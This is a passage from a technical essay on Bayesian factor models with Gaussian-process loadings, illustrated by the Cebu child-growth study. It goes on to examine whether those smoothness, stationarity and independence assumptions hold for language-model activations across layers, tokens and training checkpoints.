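The curve μ gives the average weight at each age, and each loading is also a curve. Each child has one value per factor, which stays the same at all ages. A high value of factor 1 adds a large multiple of λ₁ to the child's average curve μ. At a fixed set of ages, this is the factor model x = Λz + ε with a mean added. Λ has one row per age, and the noise variance is the same at every age. This model uses Gaussian processes for the columns of Λ, whereas many longitudinal models use them for the factor values.

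### The prior on the loading curves

The prior starts from k independent Gaussian processes, one per loading, which the paper calls parent processes. The covariance function, or kernel, of loading j is

Cⱼ(s, t) = τⱼ² exp(−(s − t)²/2ℓⱼ²),

where τⱼ² sets the size of the curve and the length-scale ℓⱼ sets its smoothness. The prior then reweights every set of curves by exp(−P/2ν). As before, P is the sum of squared inner products over all pairs, but the inner product of two curves is now the integral of λⱼ(s)λₗ(s) over the age range.

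The prior approaches the parent processes when ν is very large, because the weight is then close to one for all curves, and it concentrates on nearly orthogonal curves when ν is very small. Matuk and colleagues also prove a bound for values in between. If P exceeds some level ω for every curve in a set, the set's probability under the new prior is at most F exp(−ω/2ν) times its probability under the parent processes, where F is the constant that makes the total probability one.

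The paper overstates the limit for small ν. It gives the limiting probability of any set of non-orthogonal curves as zero, but the proof leaves out F, which grows without limit as ν shrinks. Curves drawn from the parent processes are almost never exactly orthogonal, and reweighting them cannot change that, so non-orthogonal curves have probability one at every positive ν. The probability that P exceeds a fixed positive level does go to zero, which is enough for practical purposes.

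### Sampling one loading at a time

F has no simple formula, which could have made the posterior hard to compute. The model avoids the problem because the prior for one loading is Gaussian once the others are known. With the other curves fixed, each inner product is linear in λⱼ, so P is quadratic in λⱼ. A Gaussian density multiplied by the exponential of a negative quadratic is again Gaussian. The new covariance function is

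Cⱼ(s, t) − h(s)ᵀ(νI + H)⁻¹h(t).

Here H is the covariance matrix, under the parent process, of the inner products between λⱼ and the other curves, and h(t) contains the covariances of λⱼ(t) with those inner products.

The same formula describes a Gaussian process after every inner product has been measured as zero, with noise of variance ν. With only one other curve, the variance of the inner product falls from H to Hν/(H + ν). If H is 1, setting ν = 100 leaves the variance at 0.99, while ν = 0.0001 reduces it to about 0.0001, a standard deviation of 0.01. Whenever H is much larger than ν, the result is close to ν, which explains why Matuk and colleagues saw almost no change in the inner products when they varied the length-scale and size of the curves.

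As ν goes to zero, the conditional prior approaches a Gaussian process that is exactly orthogonal to the other curves. Plumlee and Joseph introduced such a process in 2018 for computer experiments, where the other functions are known in advance.

Because the noise in the data is also Gaussian, the posterior for one loading given everything else is Gaussian too. This permits Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn from its distribution given the current values of the rest. On a grid of ages, the inverse covariance of λⱼ in this step is a sum of three matrices:

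Cⱼ⁻¹ + (1/ν) W Λ₋ⱼ Λ₋ⱼᵀ W + (1/σ²) Σᵢ zᵢⱼ² Dᵢ.

The first matrix favours smooth curves. The second penalises overlap with the other loadings, Λ₋ⱼ, using a diagonal matrix W of grid spacings to approximate the integral. The third contains the information from the data, with noise variance σ². Dᵢ is diagonal, with a one for each age at which child i was measured and zeros elsewhere, so missing visits need no special treatment. The length-scales and sizes have no such formula, so the sampler proposes new values and accepts or rejects them.

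### Why ν is 0.0001 and the constraint is soft

Matuk and colleagues tested how ν affects the sampler by simulating data from two orthogonal loadings, sin t and ½ sin 2t, and fitting five loadings with values of ν from 100 down to 0.00000001. With ν at 100 and 1, the true factors split across several fitted loadings, whose lengths never settled. At 0.000001 and below, the sampler reached the right lengths but moved so slowly that successive draws added little new information. At 0.01 and 0.0001, it converged fairly quickly and shrank the three unnecessary loadings towards zero.

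If the data contain two factors, the five fitted loadings should all lie in a two-dimensional space of curves, where at most two nonzero curves can be orthogonal to each other. The penalty therefore shrinks the other three close to zero. Without it, all five could be sizeable and still give the same ΛΛᵀ.

The paper thus recommends ν = 0.0001 because that value suits the sampler, not because of evidence about how orthogonal real growth curves are. Matuk and colleagues suggest that an analyst could tune ν for each dataset early in a sampling run.

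They prefer a soft constraint to an exact one for similar reasons. Exactly orthogonal loadings lie on a curved surface, and the simple Gaussian draws above would not stay on it. The 2026 revision compares the soft penalty with two methods that enforce orthogonality exactly and one that restores it after fitting. *Efficient Bayesian functional principal component analysis of irregularly-observed multivariate curves* describes the last method, which estimates the components up to a rotation and then makes them orthonormal. Each simulated dataset in the comparison has 100 curves on 30 time points with five true factors, and the table gives medians over 100 datasets. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as 1,000 draws from the sampler.

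| Orthogonality | Run time (seconds) | Effective sample size, λ₁ | Error in λ₁ | Error in λ₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty | 8.8 | 651 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Exact, imposed loading by loading | 18.9 | 380 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Exact, by a matrix decomposition | 32.4 | 1,023 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Restored after fitting | 62.7 | – | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The soft penalty was the fastest method, with about 74 effective draws of λ₁ per second against 20 and 32 for the exact methods. Its accuracy was about the same as theirs, so we should see its advantage as computational. An analyst who could quickly impose exact orthogonality, or quickly rotate the loadings afterwards, would lose little by doing that instead.

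### Counting factors in simulated data

The number of factors is rarely known in advance, so Matuk and colleagues fit more loadings than they expect to need. For each loading, they compute a band that contains the whole curve with 95 percent posterior probability. They discard any loading whose band contains the zero function and fit the model again.

In the 2023 version of the paper, Matuk and colleagues tested this rule on 100 curves with two true factors. The curves had 30 evenly spaced time points, and the simulation removed 25, 50 or 75 percent of them at random. The rule found two factors in 99.7 percent of runs. A method by Yao and co-authors did so in 2.3 percent, and one by Peng and Paul in 66 percent.

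The gap partly reflects the competing methods' default settings. The software for the first competing method keeps enough factors to explain 95 percent of the variance, which may not be the true number. The simulation also drew the true loadings from the new method's prior. In a test with yes-or-no rather than continuous data, the rule was right in every run when up to half the points were missing, and in 89 percent of runs when three quarters were missing.

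Matuk and colleagues' method did less well on data simulated from a competing model. They fitted the model of Yao and co-authors to the heights of 39 boys in the Berkeley growth study, then simulated new data from the fitted model, which had three factors. Their method recovered fewer than three factors in 8 of 100 runs. Its errors were otherwise comparable to those of Yao and co-authors' method and an older method by Crainiceanu and Goldsmith, while the errors of Peng and Paul's method were orders of magnitude larger.

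The 2026 simulation shows a clearer weakness. Its five factors had standard deviations of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. With all 30 time points, the rule found five factors in 64 percent of runs and four in the rest. With 10 time points per curve, it found five in only 1 percent and three in 63 percent. The rule missed the weak factors because their bands were too wide to exclude zero.

These counts can't show whether the method found the right axes, because the number of factors is the rank of ΛΛᵀ, which rotation doesn't change. The errors in the individual loadings are better evidence. In the two-factor simulation, they were consistently lower than the competing methods' errors, but the simulation was designed with nearly orthogonal true loadings. Neither simulation measures how large the method's errors would be if the true loadings overlapped, as the French and legal directions did in the earlier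 example.

### The weights of 2,898 children

The Cebu Longitudinal Health and Nutrition Survey followed mothers and children in and around Cebu City in the Philippines. Researchers weighed the children every two months from birth to age two. Matuk and colleagues analysed 2,898 of the 3,327 enrolled mother–child pairs, leaving out those who died, moved away, refused to continue or had no usable data.

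Their rule kept five factors. The first loading has roughly the same shape as the average growth curve, so it separates children who are heavier throughout from those who are lighter. The other four, unnamed in the paper, describe smaller and more complex departures.

The study's main interest was in what affects weight. The model lets four characteristics shift a child's factor values: the mother's height, the child's sex, urban or rural residence, and birth in the rainy or dry season. If cᵢ holds these characteristics for child i, then

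zᵢ = Θcᵢ + ξᵢ,

where Θ is a matrix of coefficients and ξᵢ is the part they do not explain. Children of taller mothers were generally heavier. Girls were lighter than boys, by a small amount at birth and by an amount that grew rapidly over the first six months. Residence and season had effects close to zero, with considerable uncertainty.

Breastfeeding and illness could change from visit to visit, so the model gives them their own curves outside the factors. Breastfed children tended to weigh less than others at later ages. The difference grew with the length of breastfeeding up to about one year, then levelled off. Diarrhoea reduced weight more than fever did, and fever more than cough.

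Matuk and colleagues compared their model with the older one by Crainiceanu and Goldsmith, which estimates the loadings first and then treats them as known. The results were largely similar, although the older model gave a larger effect of birth season and a smaller effect of breastfeeding. The new model scored 196 points better on a standard measure of predictive fit, with a standard error of 114, which is modest evidence in its favour.

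These conclusions do not depend on the choice of axes. The effect of characteristic q on weight at age t is

λ₁(t)Θ₁q + … + λₖ(t)Θₖq,

or ΛΘ in matrix form. Rotating the factors replaces Λ by ΛQ and Θ by QᵀΘ, and ΛQQᵀΘ = ΛΘ. Any rotation of the five loadings would give the same growth difference between boys and girls. The effects of breastfeeding and illness do not involve the loadings at all. The study is therefore good evidence that the model is useful for estimating such effects, but it provides almost none that the five separate loadings correspond to separate biological causes.

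### What fixes the rotation

The child-specific factor values are independent Gaussians, so the likelihood is the same for every rotation. Only the prior, which consists of the parent processes and the penalty, can favor particular axes.

Suppose first that all the loadings share one kernel, with the same size and length-scale. On a grid of ages, let C be the covariance matrix that the kernel gives. Apart from a constant, the log density of the parent processes is

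−½ (λ₁ᵀC⁻¹λ₁ + … + λₖᵀC⁻¹λₖ) = −½ tr(ΛᵀC⁻¹Λ),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Replacing Λ by ΛQ gives tr(QᵀΛᵀC⁻¹ΛQ), which equals tr(ΛᵀC⁻¹Λ) because QQᵀ = I. The parent processes then have no preferred axes. Only the penalty does, and as in the plain factor model it can separate the axes only through differences in variance.

Separate kernels change this. Each loading then has its own matrix Cⱼ, and the sum of λⱼᵀCⱼ⁻¹λⱼ generally changes under rotation. Consider a slow curve u and a fast curve v, which are orthogonal and have length one. Let the first kernel give variance 4 along u and 0.1 along v, and let the second give variance 1 along both. If λ₁ = u and λ₂ = v, turning the axes by an angle θ multiplies the density of the parent processes by

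exp(−4.875 sin²θ).

The density falls to 9 percent of its original value at 45 degrees and to less than 1 percent at 90 degrees, where the two curves have swapped places. The penalty is zero at every angle because the curves have equal lengths. If their squared lengths differed by about 0.04, a penalty with ν = 0.0001 would lower the density at 45 degrees about as much as the kernels do.

The Cebu model estimates a separate length-scale and size for each loading, so both the kernels and the penalty can influence its axes. In the two-factor simulation, the true loadings had the same length-scale and size, so smoothness could not systematically help determine the axes.

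Neither influence grows with the number of children, because each loading is a single curve that all the children share. Weighing more children would determine ΛΛᵀ more precisely, but rotating the loadings would still leave the likelihood unchanged, and the 9 percent in the example would stay the same.

Gu and Shen (2020), in *Generalized probabilistic principal component analysis of correlated data*, instead let the factor values change over time. Their model has fixed, orthonormal loadings and a Gaussian process for each factor. It uses the same product of loadings and factors as the longitudinal model, with their roles exchanged. They prove that when all the factors share one kernel, the likelihood is highest at Λ = UR, where the data determine the columns of U and R is any rotation. R is arbitrary because the maximised expression is a sum of terms λⱼᵀGλⱼ with the same matrix G for every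 factor, and rotating the loadings does not change that sum.

When each factor has its own kernel, each term has its own matrix Gⱼ, and rotating the loadings generally changes the sum. A factor that varies slowly and one that varies quickly leave different patterns in the data, and mixing them would fit worse. This difference affects the likelihood, so a longer series of measurements can provide more evidence about the axes. Gu and Shen's result also shows that orthogonality by itself adds little here, since the loadings are orthonormal with either shared or separate kernels, but the rotation is determined only with separate ones.

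### Sparse loadings and correlated trajectories

Two recent groups of models for molecular data leave out the orthogonality penalty and assume that most loadings are zero. *A scalable Bayesian functional factor model for high-dimensional longitudinal molecular data* (Jaoua, Temko and Ruffieux, 2026) models up to 20,000 variables at once. Each patient has a trajectory for every factor, and each variable has a constant loading on every factor. The prior on each loading is a spike-and-slab mixture of an exact zero and a Gaussian. By default, the expected number of nonzero loadings per factor under this prior is only about one, however many variables there are, although the data can support more.

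Orthogonality still appears in this model, but in a different place. Each factor's trajectory is a sum of orthogonal curves in time, while the columns of loadings may be at any angle. The trajectories of different factors are uncorrelated. The covariance between variable j at time s and a different variable l at time t is then

bⱼ₁bₗ₁σ₁(s, t) + … + bⱼₖbₗₖσₖ(s, t),

where bⱼ₁ is the loading of variable j on factor 1 and σ₁ is the covariance function of that factor over time. If all the factors had the same covariance function, the loadings would enter only through BBᵀ, and the data could not determine their rotation. The preference for zeros would have to do so. In the example of the four tests, such a prior would favour the verbal and mathematical factors, between which and their rotations the orthogonality penalty cannot choose. If the covariance functions differ, the data also help to determine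 the axes.

Jaoua and colleagues applied the model to COVID-19 patients, using 57 blood markers in one analysis and the activity of 13,177 genes in another. It recovered groups of markers associated with inflammation, interferon (a protein that helps fight viruses) and immune cells. The patients' scores followed disease severity. These results give the factors some support from outside the model, which the Cebu loadings lack.

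A second group of models drops the assumption that factors are independent. In *Dynamic Factor Analysis with Dependent Gaussian Processes for High-Dimensional Gene Expression Trajectories*, Cai, Goudie and colleagues (2023) argue that the activity of biological pathways should be correlated because the pathways interact. They build each factor's trajectory from two sources of random noise, one shared by all the factors and one specific to that factor, and smooth both over time. The shared source makes the trajectories correlated. The loadings are constant over time and mostly zero. They first applied the model to measurements of 11,961 genes from 17 volunteers infected with influenza.

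Cai, Goudie and Tom (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Analysis for Sparse and Irregular Longitudinal Data*, adapt the model to patients with few visits. Their data cover 35 metabolites (small molecules in the blood) in 101 COVID-19 patients, about half of whom had only two measurements. With so little data, the fitted trajectories can become too wiggly, so the method penalises roughness. Using it, they found that the kynurenine pathway, a set of related metabolites, was associated with severity.

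The previous section showed that an orthogonality penalty does not determine the axes when the factors are correlated. The zeros in the loading matrix, and to some extent the assumed form of the trajectories, must determine them instead. Biologists have reason to expect zeros because a pathway usually involves a small share of all genes. There is no comparable reason to expect orthogonal loadings in either the Cebu study or these molecular studies.

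In the 2023 version, Matuk and colleagues wrote that it would be interesting to "further study this approach including outside of the functional data setting". Functional data are data in the form of curves, such as measurements over time. In the 2026 revision, they suggest replacing the parent Gaussian processes with ordinary multivariate Gaussians, which would give a prior for any loading matrix, including one fitted to activations. If every column had the same multivariate Gaussian, only the penalty would fix the rotation, as before.

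## Checking the Gaussian-process and longitudinal assumptions against activations

The growth study weighed many children at a series of ages, and its prior assumed that each loading changes gradually with age. To use such a model on a neural network, an analyst has to choose what takes the place of the child, the age and the weight. Four axes could take the place of age:

| Axis | Subject | One measurement | Points on the axis |
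|---|---|---|---|
| Age (growth study) | a child | a weight | up to 13 visits |
| Coordinate number | one activation | one coordinate | 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B |
| Layer depth | one token in a text | the activation after one layer | 36 layers in Qwen2.5-3B |
| Token position | one text | the activation at one token | hundreds or thousands |
| Training step | one token in a fixed text | the activation from one saved checkpoint | as many as the developers saved |

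With coordinate number as the axis, each measurement is a single number and the growth model carries over unchanged. On the other three axes, each measurement is a whole vector, x(t), and the model can take two forms. In one, the directions move along the axis and each subject keeps one value per factor, as the children did:

x(t) = μ(t) + Λ(t)z + ε(t).

In the other, the directions stay fixed and the factor values move, as in the model that Gu and Shen analysed:

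x(t) = μ + Λz(t) + ε(t).

The fixed form is simpler and gives each factor one direction to interpret, but it works only if a single Λ fits the whole axis.

### Coordinate number

The growth model's kernel makes a loading's entries similar at neighbouring coordinates. With a length-scale of 10, the entries at coordinates 100 and 101 have a prior correlation of 0.995, while those at coordinates 100 and 150 are practically independent. However, the numbering of coordinates is arbitrary, so smoothness across them has no meaning. Swapping coordinates 101 and 900 in every part of the network that reads from or writes to the residual stream leaves the network's outputs unchanged but changes which directions the prior favours.

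Matuk and colleagues suggest a version with ordinary multivariate Gaussians, which avoids this problem. But if those Gaussians treat all coordinates alike, the model no longer has any longitudinal structure.

### Layer depth

Layers have a real order, and successive activations resemble each other because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured this resemblance in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of 1,000 short texts, at 64 points along the network's depth: one before each attention step and one before each MLP step, the part of a layer that processes every position separately. Across texts, the correlation between a coordinate's values at successive points was typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose with depth. The changes between points stayed roughly constant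 in size in the early layers and grew fastest in the last third of the network, whereas the growth model's kernel has one variance and one length-scale for the whole axis.

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, asked whether a single linear map could describe every step from one layer to the next. They used prompts from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and fitted one map per subject to activations from Qwen2.5-3B. Averaged over subjects, the map explained these shares of the next activation's squared length:

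| Step | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Token embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 0.48 |
| Steps between layers 3 and 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to layer 36 | 0.73 |

A negative share means the error was larger than the activation itself. All seven models in the study had a smooth interior and a jump at each end. Much of the success in the interior comes from activations changing little. On five of the subjects, the map's average error was 19.0 percent of the activation's length, against 24.5 percent for predicting no change. A Gaussian process over depth would be most plausible if it left out the first few layers and the last.

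The strengths of individual directions may change abruptly across layers even where activations change smoothly. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream from every layer. They expected a feature that switched on at some layer to stay on in later ones. For a given token, though, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer could differ between tokens. The variance of a feature's active layers was about 100 times larger over many tokens than for a single token. The findings were much the same when the layers were first aligned with learned linear maps. Some of the switching may come from the autoencoder, which keeps only the 32 largest coefficients for each activation, so a small decline can set a coefficient to zero.

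The shared dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as separate dictionaries for each layer, so a large enough set of directions can describe all the layers. However, the strengths of those directions do not follow the smooth curves that a Gaussian process would produce.

An analyst who linked factors across layers by the similarity of their directions would miss many of the strongest connections. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases in which a residual-stream feature and an MLP feature jointly predict a feature one layer later, then removed the MLP feature to test its effect. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, they found 38,125 strong effects. In 88 percent of them, the later feature's direction was more than 45 degrees from both earlier ones. In a more limited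 check on Gemma-3-4B, the figure was 54 percent. These percentages do not measure how far a single feature's direction drifts.

### Training step

Some developers save checkpoints during training, so researchers can pass the same text through a network at different stages. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000. They matched features between checkpoints by whether they responded to the same tokens. The rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold within the first 1,000 steps and about another tenfold over the rest of training, so no single length-scale suits both periods. Measuring training on a logarithmic scale might help, but seven points are too few to estimate a kernel with any confidence.

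The directions took much longer to settle than the firing patterns. In Pythia-160M, the study identified 51 features that persisted through most of training. At step 1,000, their responses to individual tokens already correlated strongly with their final responses, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Replacing the 51 final directions with the step-1,000 versions raised the model's log loss by 0.96 nats, slightly more than the 0.90 nats from removing the features altogether.

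A single Λ therefore cannot describe all of training. The pattern looks more like the growth model, in which each subject's factor values stay fixed while the loadings change. However, two autoencoders trained separately on the same network can learn different directions, which may explain some of the apparent change. The study also does not establish whether the directions change smoothly between checkpoints, as a Gaussian process would require.

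### Token position

Token position is the closest counterpart to age, and each text corresponds to a child. Texts are plentiful, and a fixed Λ is plausible because the same weights process every position. Sparse autoencoders already use one dictionary for all positions.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how activations in two language models depend on earlier tokens. Up to 500 preceding activations could reproduce as much as 80 percent of the variance of the current one. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, any 500 directions would capture about 22 percent of a randomly oriented vector by chance, and the rest of the 80 percent reflects real dependence on the context.

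The dependence between activations was not stationary. A process is stationary when its statistics are the same everywhere along the axis, so the covariance between two points depends only on the distance between them. In both language models, the correlation between activations a fixed number of tokens apart varied with their position in the text. The number of dimensions the activations occupied also rose steadily with position, while it stayed almost flat in an artificial stationary series built for comparison. The growth model's kernel would not capture either change.

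Lubana and colleagues also showed that standard sparse autoencoders treat tokens as independent draws. The training objective is a sum of separate terms, one per token, so shuffling the tokens doesn't change it. The same is true of the plain factor model's likelihood.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder. Both parts use the same dictionary. They trained it on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, and its reconstruction error matched that of the best standard autoencoder. The predictable part made up 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance, while the remainder explained 64 to 66 percent. So most of the variation between tokens' activations was not predicted from earlier tokens.

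They then divided the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves with equal energy, and compared each half with the methods' coefficients on a similarity scale from 0 to 1:

| Coefficients | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Sparse remainder | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Even the slow half is not always smooth. In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear boundaries between events, the predictable coefficients were much more alike within an event than across events. This suggests that they stay roughly level during an event and jump between events, and the growth model's kernel would blur those jumps.

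### Temporal sparse autoencoders

A more direct way to use token order is to train features to persist across tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserved 20 percent of an autoencoder's 16,000 features for content that should persist. An extra loss term makes these features' values similar at adjacent tokens of the same text and dissimilar between different texts. The second requirement prevents the autoencoder from satisfying the first by keeping every feature constant.

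They measured smoothness by how abruptly active features change between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores are smoother. The comparison is with a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has the same split into two groups but no term for persistence. On Gemma-2-2B the results were:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | All features | Reserved 20 percent | Other 80 percent |
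|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The reserved features became smoother while the others became rougher, and the overall score hardly changed. The extra term therefore seems mainly to have separated slowly changing content from quickly changing content. The reserved features also tracked topics better, and steering the model with them produced more coherent text than steering with standard features.

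Bhalla and colleagues also tried a plain penalty on squared changes between adjacent tokens, which is closer to what a smooth Gaussian-process prior does. In Pythia-160M, this penalty made the reserved features less smooth than the original term did. It also lowered the accuracy of classifiers that used the features, by 0.07 for identifying a question's topic and by 0.10 for identifying which question a token came from.

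Some content lasts far longer than two tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, then trained an autoencoder to predict the average of a neighbouring passage. The model processed the two passages separately, so neither could influence the other's activations. They then tested retrieval of another passage from the same document that shared few words with the first. The right passage was among the top five results 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for a temporal sparse autoencoder.

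### Gaussian process factor analysis

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record many neurons at once, and they often use Gaussian process factor analysis, the fixed-direction form with a Gaussian process for each factor. In *Probabilistic Encoding Models for Multivariate Neural Data*, Triplett and Goodhill (2019) describe it as a series of factor models, one per time point, linked by factor values that change smoothly over time. It can follow brain activity within a single trial, whereas ordinary factor analysis pools many trials. The factors can share one timescale or each have their own, which takes more computation.

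*Spatiotemporal dynamics of human high gamma discriminate naturalistic behavioral states* (Alasfour, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) applied Gaussian-process factor analysis to recordings from electrodes in two epilepsy patients. The factors varied in smoothness, and both smooth and rapidly changing activity helped distinguish behaviours such as talking and using electronic devices.

Gu and Shen's result showed that separate kernels can fix the rotation. The covariance between different times shows why. Let kⱼ(τ) be the correlation of factor j with itself τ steps later, and let K(τ) be the diagonal matrix of these correlations. If the noise is independent from one step to the next, it drops out of the covariance between x(t + τ) and x(t), leaving

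C(τ) = ΛK(τ)Λᵀ.

Rotating the loadings to ΛQ changes the factors' own covariance at this lag from K(τ) to QᵀK(τ)Q. For two factors and a rotation by θ, the off-diagonal entry of that matrix has size

|k₁(τ) − k₂(τ)| · |sin θ cos θ|.

This is zero at every angle if the correlations are equal. If they differ, the rotated factors are correlated across time, which contradicts the assumption that they are independent. *Sparse Linear Identifiable Multivariate Modeling* (Henao and Winther, 2010) uses this argument to show that the model is identifiable when no two factors have the same covariance function. The signs and order of the factors are still undetermined, as Cai and colleagues note for their gene-expression model.

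The columns of Λ do not have to be orthogonal. Within the factor subspace Λ can be written as a square matrix, and the factors' contribution to the covariance at lag zero is C(0) = ΛΛᵀ. Then

C(τ)C(0)⁻¹ = ΛK(τ)Λᵀ(ΛΛᵀ)⁻¹ = ΛK(τ)Λ⁻¹.

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of Λ, whatever the angles between them, and the eigenvalues are each factor's correlation between neighbouring tokens. In the earlier example, French text lies along (2, 0) and legal text along (0.5, 0.87). If the French factor's correlation is 0.9 and the legal factor's is 0.2, then C(1)C(0)⁻¹ has rows (0.9, −0.4) and (0, 0.2). Its eigenvectors are the French and legal directions, 60 degrees apart. The orthogonality penalty put the second axis 37 degrees from the legal direction.

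Adding the penalty to such a model would therefore worsen the fit whenever the true directions overlap. Bock, Aubet and colleagues (2022), in *Online Time Series Anomaly Detection with State Space Gaussian Processes*, require orthogonal loadings to speed up computation and separate the factors. They acknowledge that this lowers the likelihood if the best-fitting loadings are not orthogonal, but accept the loss because the model's other assumptions are also approximate.

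Timescales fix the axes better when they differ more. *Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* (2018) shows that a standard algorithm for this problem cannot distinguish factors whose autocovariances agree at every lag it uses. *Blind Source Separation* (2016) warns that near-agreement also gives unreliable results in practice. For factors scaled to variance one, the error in the axes follows the earlier formula for principal axes, with k₁(τ) − k₂(τ) in place of the gap in variance. With correlations of 0.90 and 0.89 at lag 1, an error of 0.01 in the estimated covariance between the factors again turns the axes by 32 degrees. Longer lags can help. If these correlations decay geometrically, they are 0.39 and 0.35 at lag 9, and the same error turns the axes by 14 degrees. *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (2026) reports a simulation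 of three Gaussian series with correlations of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 between neighbouring points. One lag constrained the axes only weakly, and adding lags strengthened the constraint overall.

### Whether timescales can fix the axes in text

The results on token position give some reason for optimism, since activations clearly contain both slow and fast content. The jumps between events don't invalidate the argument, because it uses only covariances. *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices* (2014) assumes that different factors are uncorrelated at every lag and that their covariances don't change over time, but nothing about the shape of their distributions. Even if those covariances changed, the argument would still hold as long as Λ stayed fixed, because an average of matrices of the form ΛKΛᵀ with diagonal K has the same form.

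Separating individual directions is harder than separating slow content from fast. French text and legal text both tend to last for a whole document, so their factors would probably have nearly the same timescale, and rotation could still mix them. The gaps between the factors' correlations also shrink as factors are added. If a hundred factors have correlations spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighboring values are only about 0.01 apart. Temporal Feature Analysis and the temporal sparse autoencoder divide content into two groups and do not estimate a timescale for each direction. Their results therefore support using timescales to separate a slow subspace from a fast one, but not yet to find individual axes.

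Correlated factors are another obstacle. Legal language may make formal vocabulary more likely a few tokens later, which would give K(τ) nonzero off-diagonal entries and shift the eigenvectors away from the true directions. Distance along a text is also less well defined than distance in time. The brain recordings used 250-millisecond bins, but a token may be a whole word or a fragment, and a different tokeniser would change the distances between the same words.

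Finally, a model can keep representing content after it stops being relevant. When Bhalla and colleagues spliced unrelated passages together, most of the leading features switched at the joins, but some stayed active in the next passage. A long timescale may therefore reflect how long the network retains information as well as how long the text stays on one subject.

### Dependence between tokens

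The growth model treats children as independent, which is reasonable when knowing one child's weight does little to help predict another's. The assumption fails if each token is treated as a subject, because attention lets every activation depend on all the earlier tokens, and tokens in the same text share a topic and an author.

The fitted Λ may still be close to the truth, but its uncertainty will be understated. For a Gaussian factor whose correlation between neighbouring tokens is ρ and decays geometrically, N consecutive tokens determine the variance about as well as N(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²) independent ones. This affects how close two factor variances can be before their axes become unreliable. Szwagier and Pennec's criterion gives these thresholds for 100 million activations:

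| ρ | Equivalent independent samples | Smallest reliable relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 0.12 percent |
| 0.9 | about 10 million | 0.35 percent |
| 0.99 | about 1 million | 1 percent |

Treating whole texts as subjects fits the model better. An analyst who keeps the token-level model can estimate its uncertainty by resampling whole documents instead of tokens. Passages split from the same document would not be independent, since Wang and colleagues could predict one passage's average activation from its neighbour's.

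### Gaussian factor values

A Gaussian factor is almost never exactly zero, and it lies within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero only 8 percent of the time. By contrast, Bhalla and colleagues' sparse autoencoders used an average of 20 of their 16,000 features per token, about 0.1 percent, and still explained 94 percent of the variance in Pythia-160M and 75 percent in Gemma-2-2B. This shows that a strongly non-Gaussian description fits well, but it does not prove that the network's own factors are sparse, because the training method imposes the sparsity. The result counts against the Gaussian model of activations, although non-Gaussian factors can also help determine the axes.

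Extreme values cause a more immediate problem. In many language models, a few residual-stream coordinates reach values far larger than the rest, called massive activations, often at the first token. Suppose a coordinate normally has variance 1 but takes the value 100 once in every 1,000 tokens. Its variance rises to about 11, and a principal axis may then point almost entirely along that coordinate. The factor model uses only covariances, which can be the same for rare spikes as for a factor that is active all the time. Removing the first token or rescaling the coordinates would change the result, so an analyst who does either should report it.

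### Computing cost

The growth study's sampler draws new factor values for each of 2,898 children in every round. With ten factors and 100 million activations, one round would need a billion draws. The plain Gaussian factor model can be fitted without these draws, because its likelihood depends on the data only through their mean and covariance, which can be computed in a single pass. For Gemma-2-2B, the covariance matrix is 2,304 by 2,304, however many tokens are used.

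Factors that vary over time lose part of this advantage. An approximate method can collect one more covariance matrix for each lag, but exact calculations need the full sequences. Computing time for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of time points, so a text ten times as long takes about a thousand times as long to process. Bock and colleagues avoid this by rewriting each process so that its current state depends only on the previous one, which makes computation grow in proportion to the length of the series. If the loadings are orthonormal and the noise is equal in every coordinate, the factors can also be computed separately and in parallel.

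### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | Meaning in a growth study | Status for activations | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the axis has meaning | Ages are months apart | False for coordinate number; only approximate for layers, tokens and training steps | The prior favours directions for arbitrary reasons |
| Values change smoothly | Loadings change gradually with age | Smooth in the middle layers, with jumps at both ends; mixed over tokens; very fast early in training | The model blurs real jumps |
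| One Λ serves the whole axis (fixed form only) | Not assumed, since loadings vary with age | Plausible over tokens; workable over layers with a large dictionary; false over training | A fitted direction averages several different ones |
| The kernel is stationary | Covariance depends only on the age gap | False over tokens; doubtful over layers and training | One length-scale is too stiff in some places and too loose in others |
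| Subjects are independent | Children grow independently | False for tokens in one text; reasonable for separate documents | Uncertainty is too small |
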